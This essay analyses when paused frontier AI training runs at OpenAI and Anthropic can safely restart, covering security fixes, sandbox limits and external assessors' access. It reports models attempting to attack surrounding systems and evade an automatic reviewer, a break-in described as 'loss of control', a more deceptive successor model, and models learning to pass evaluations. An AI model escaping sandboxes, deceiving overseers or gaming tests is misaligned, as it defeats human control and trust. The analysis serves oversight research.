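A date is the easiest restart condition to meet, because the company only has to wait. It helps staff plan other work for the chips, and a minimum period can keep an investigation from being rushed. But a delay doesn't make anything safer by itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the purpose of the delay as improving security and alignment. Anthropic could improve both by January and still fall short of what the next model needs. The date is less arbitrary because the delay could be extended, but Anthropic's announced measures don't include a score or test result that would trigger an extension.

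Completed fixes are a better condition for restarting, and Anthropic has reported some. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. These changes are substantial, but the number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws remain.

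A company can estimate the remainder by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists:

*total flaws ≈ flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both*

If team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30 and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 of them, leaving about 10. If only five are on both lists, the estimated total is 240, and the teams have found just 65. The company should then keep searching, even though it has fixed more flaws than in the first case. The estimate is too low if both teams look in the same places, which is likely if both use the same AI model to search.

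A fix also has to be installed before it protects a system. During its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Systems using the existing release stayed vulnerable for months. A restart condition should require staff to repeat the attack on the repaired system, since a ticket marked "fixed" may refer only to a change that nobody has installed.

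Even perfect repairs would not establish how the model behaves. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July break-in. The test gave models an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

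These results are encouraging, but many violations could still occur. As with rehearsals of a stop system, 300 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, an RL run that attempted similar tasks a million times would produce 10,000 escape attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests, so no realistic set of evaluations can replace a secure sandbox.

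A developer can also satisfy this condition too easily by testing only for the last failure. OpenAI said in July that it had used failures from its long-running model to build new evaluations before restoring limited internal access. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, which could help with failures that the new evaluations missed. But if the company trains a model to pass these evaluations, a good score may show only that the model has learned to avoid the specific mistakes they test for. The company should keep some tests out of training and add new ones that are not based on the incident.

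Evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Less than a month later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than the original. The large run that restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 came from it. If it did, the stricter requirements OpenAI had introduced for that run did not prevent it from producing a more deceptive model.

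A stronger condition would require both fixes and evidence about the exact checkpoint to be resumed, and use a date only to schedule the review. The company should write down the results it needs before seeing any. OpenAI's shift between August 18 and September 1 would then have been easy to assess, because the company would have stated the required evidence of alignment as a number.

### What outsiders could check

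OpenAI announced its August 28 restart four days later, but it did not publish its account of the October 1 restart until October 23. For those three weeks, the public had no official confirmation that frontier training had resumed, and no chance to question the repairs before the restart.

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, were inside OpenAI during the summer halt for a pilot review that ran from July 21 to August 11. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. But they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their findings could help OpenAI improve the system but could not show that the new version was ready for the August restart.

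The two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot is useful evidence that the old monitoring had serious gaps, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI had closed them by October 1, because the patches are unverified.

The agreements OpenAI signed on November 16 are better suited to checking a run. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's work includes checking whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine safeguards. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI described the assessments as complementing its safety cases. If the assessors can read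 those cases, they could test whether the evidence supports the claims.

The terms on disclosure have also improved. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Access is still limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

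These limits matter for a restart because the most useful witness may be an engineer who thinks a repair is incomplete. That engineer is unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company first. None of the published terms lets an assessor delay a run, either.

In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The count of 80 is the state's, and no court has tested OpenAI's answer. If the case proceeds, the state could seek internal records of who approved the restarts and what they knew, which none of the voluntary reviews has made public.

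According to OpenAI's account of November 18, some of the conditions for restarting are permanent, including offline training and stronger evidence of alignment throughout a run. IT之家 reported that OpenAI accepted that safety cases would slow its releases. It also reported that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models, so the company now adds virtual machines and separate network and cloud boundaries.

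The account is less helpful about the October restart. OpenAI had published its guidelines three days earlier, and The Tribune and The Straits Times attributed the restart to testing and repairs, without mentioning a safety case. OpenAI is not known to have released a completed safety case for any run, even a redacted one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three executives with a proposed veto reviewed one before October 1, or what level of risk they accepted.

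Anthropic's January run offers a better opportunity for outside review because its start date is public in advance. In December, the company could show METR's evaluators the conditions for starting and the latest test results, then let them publish an opinion before training begins.
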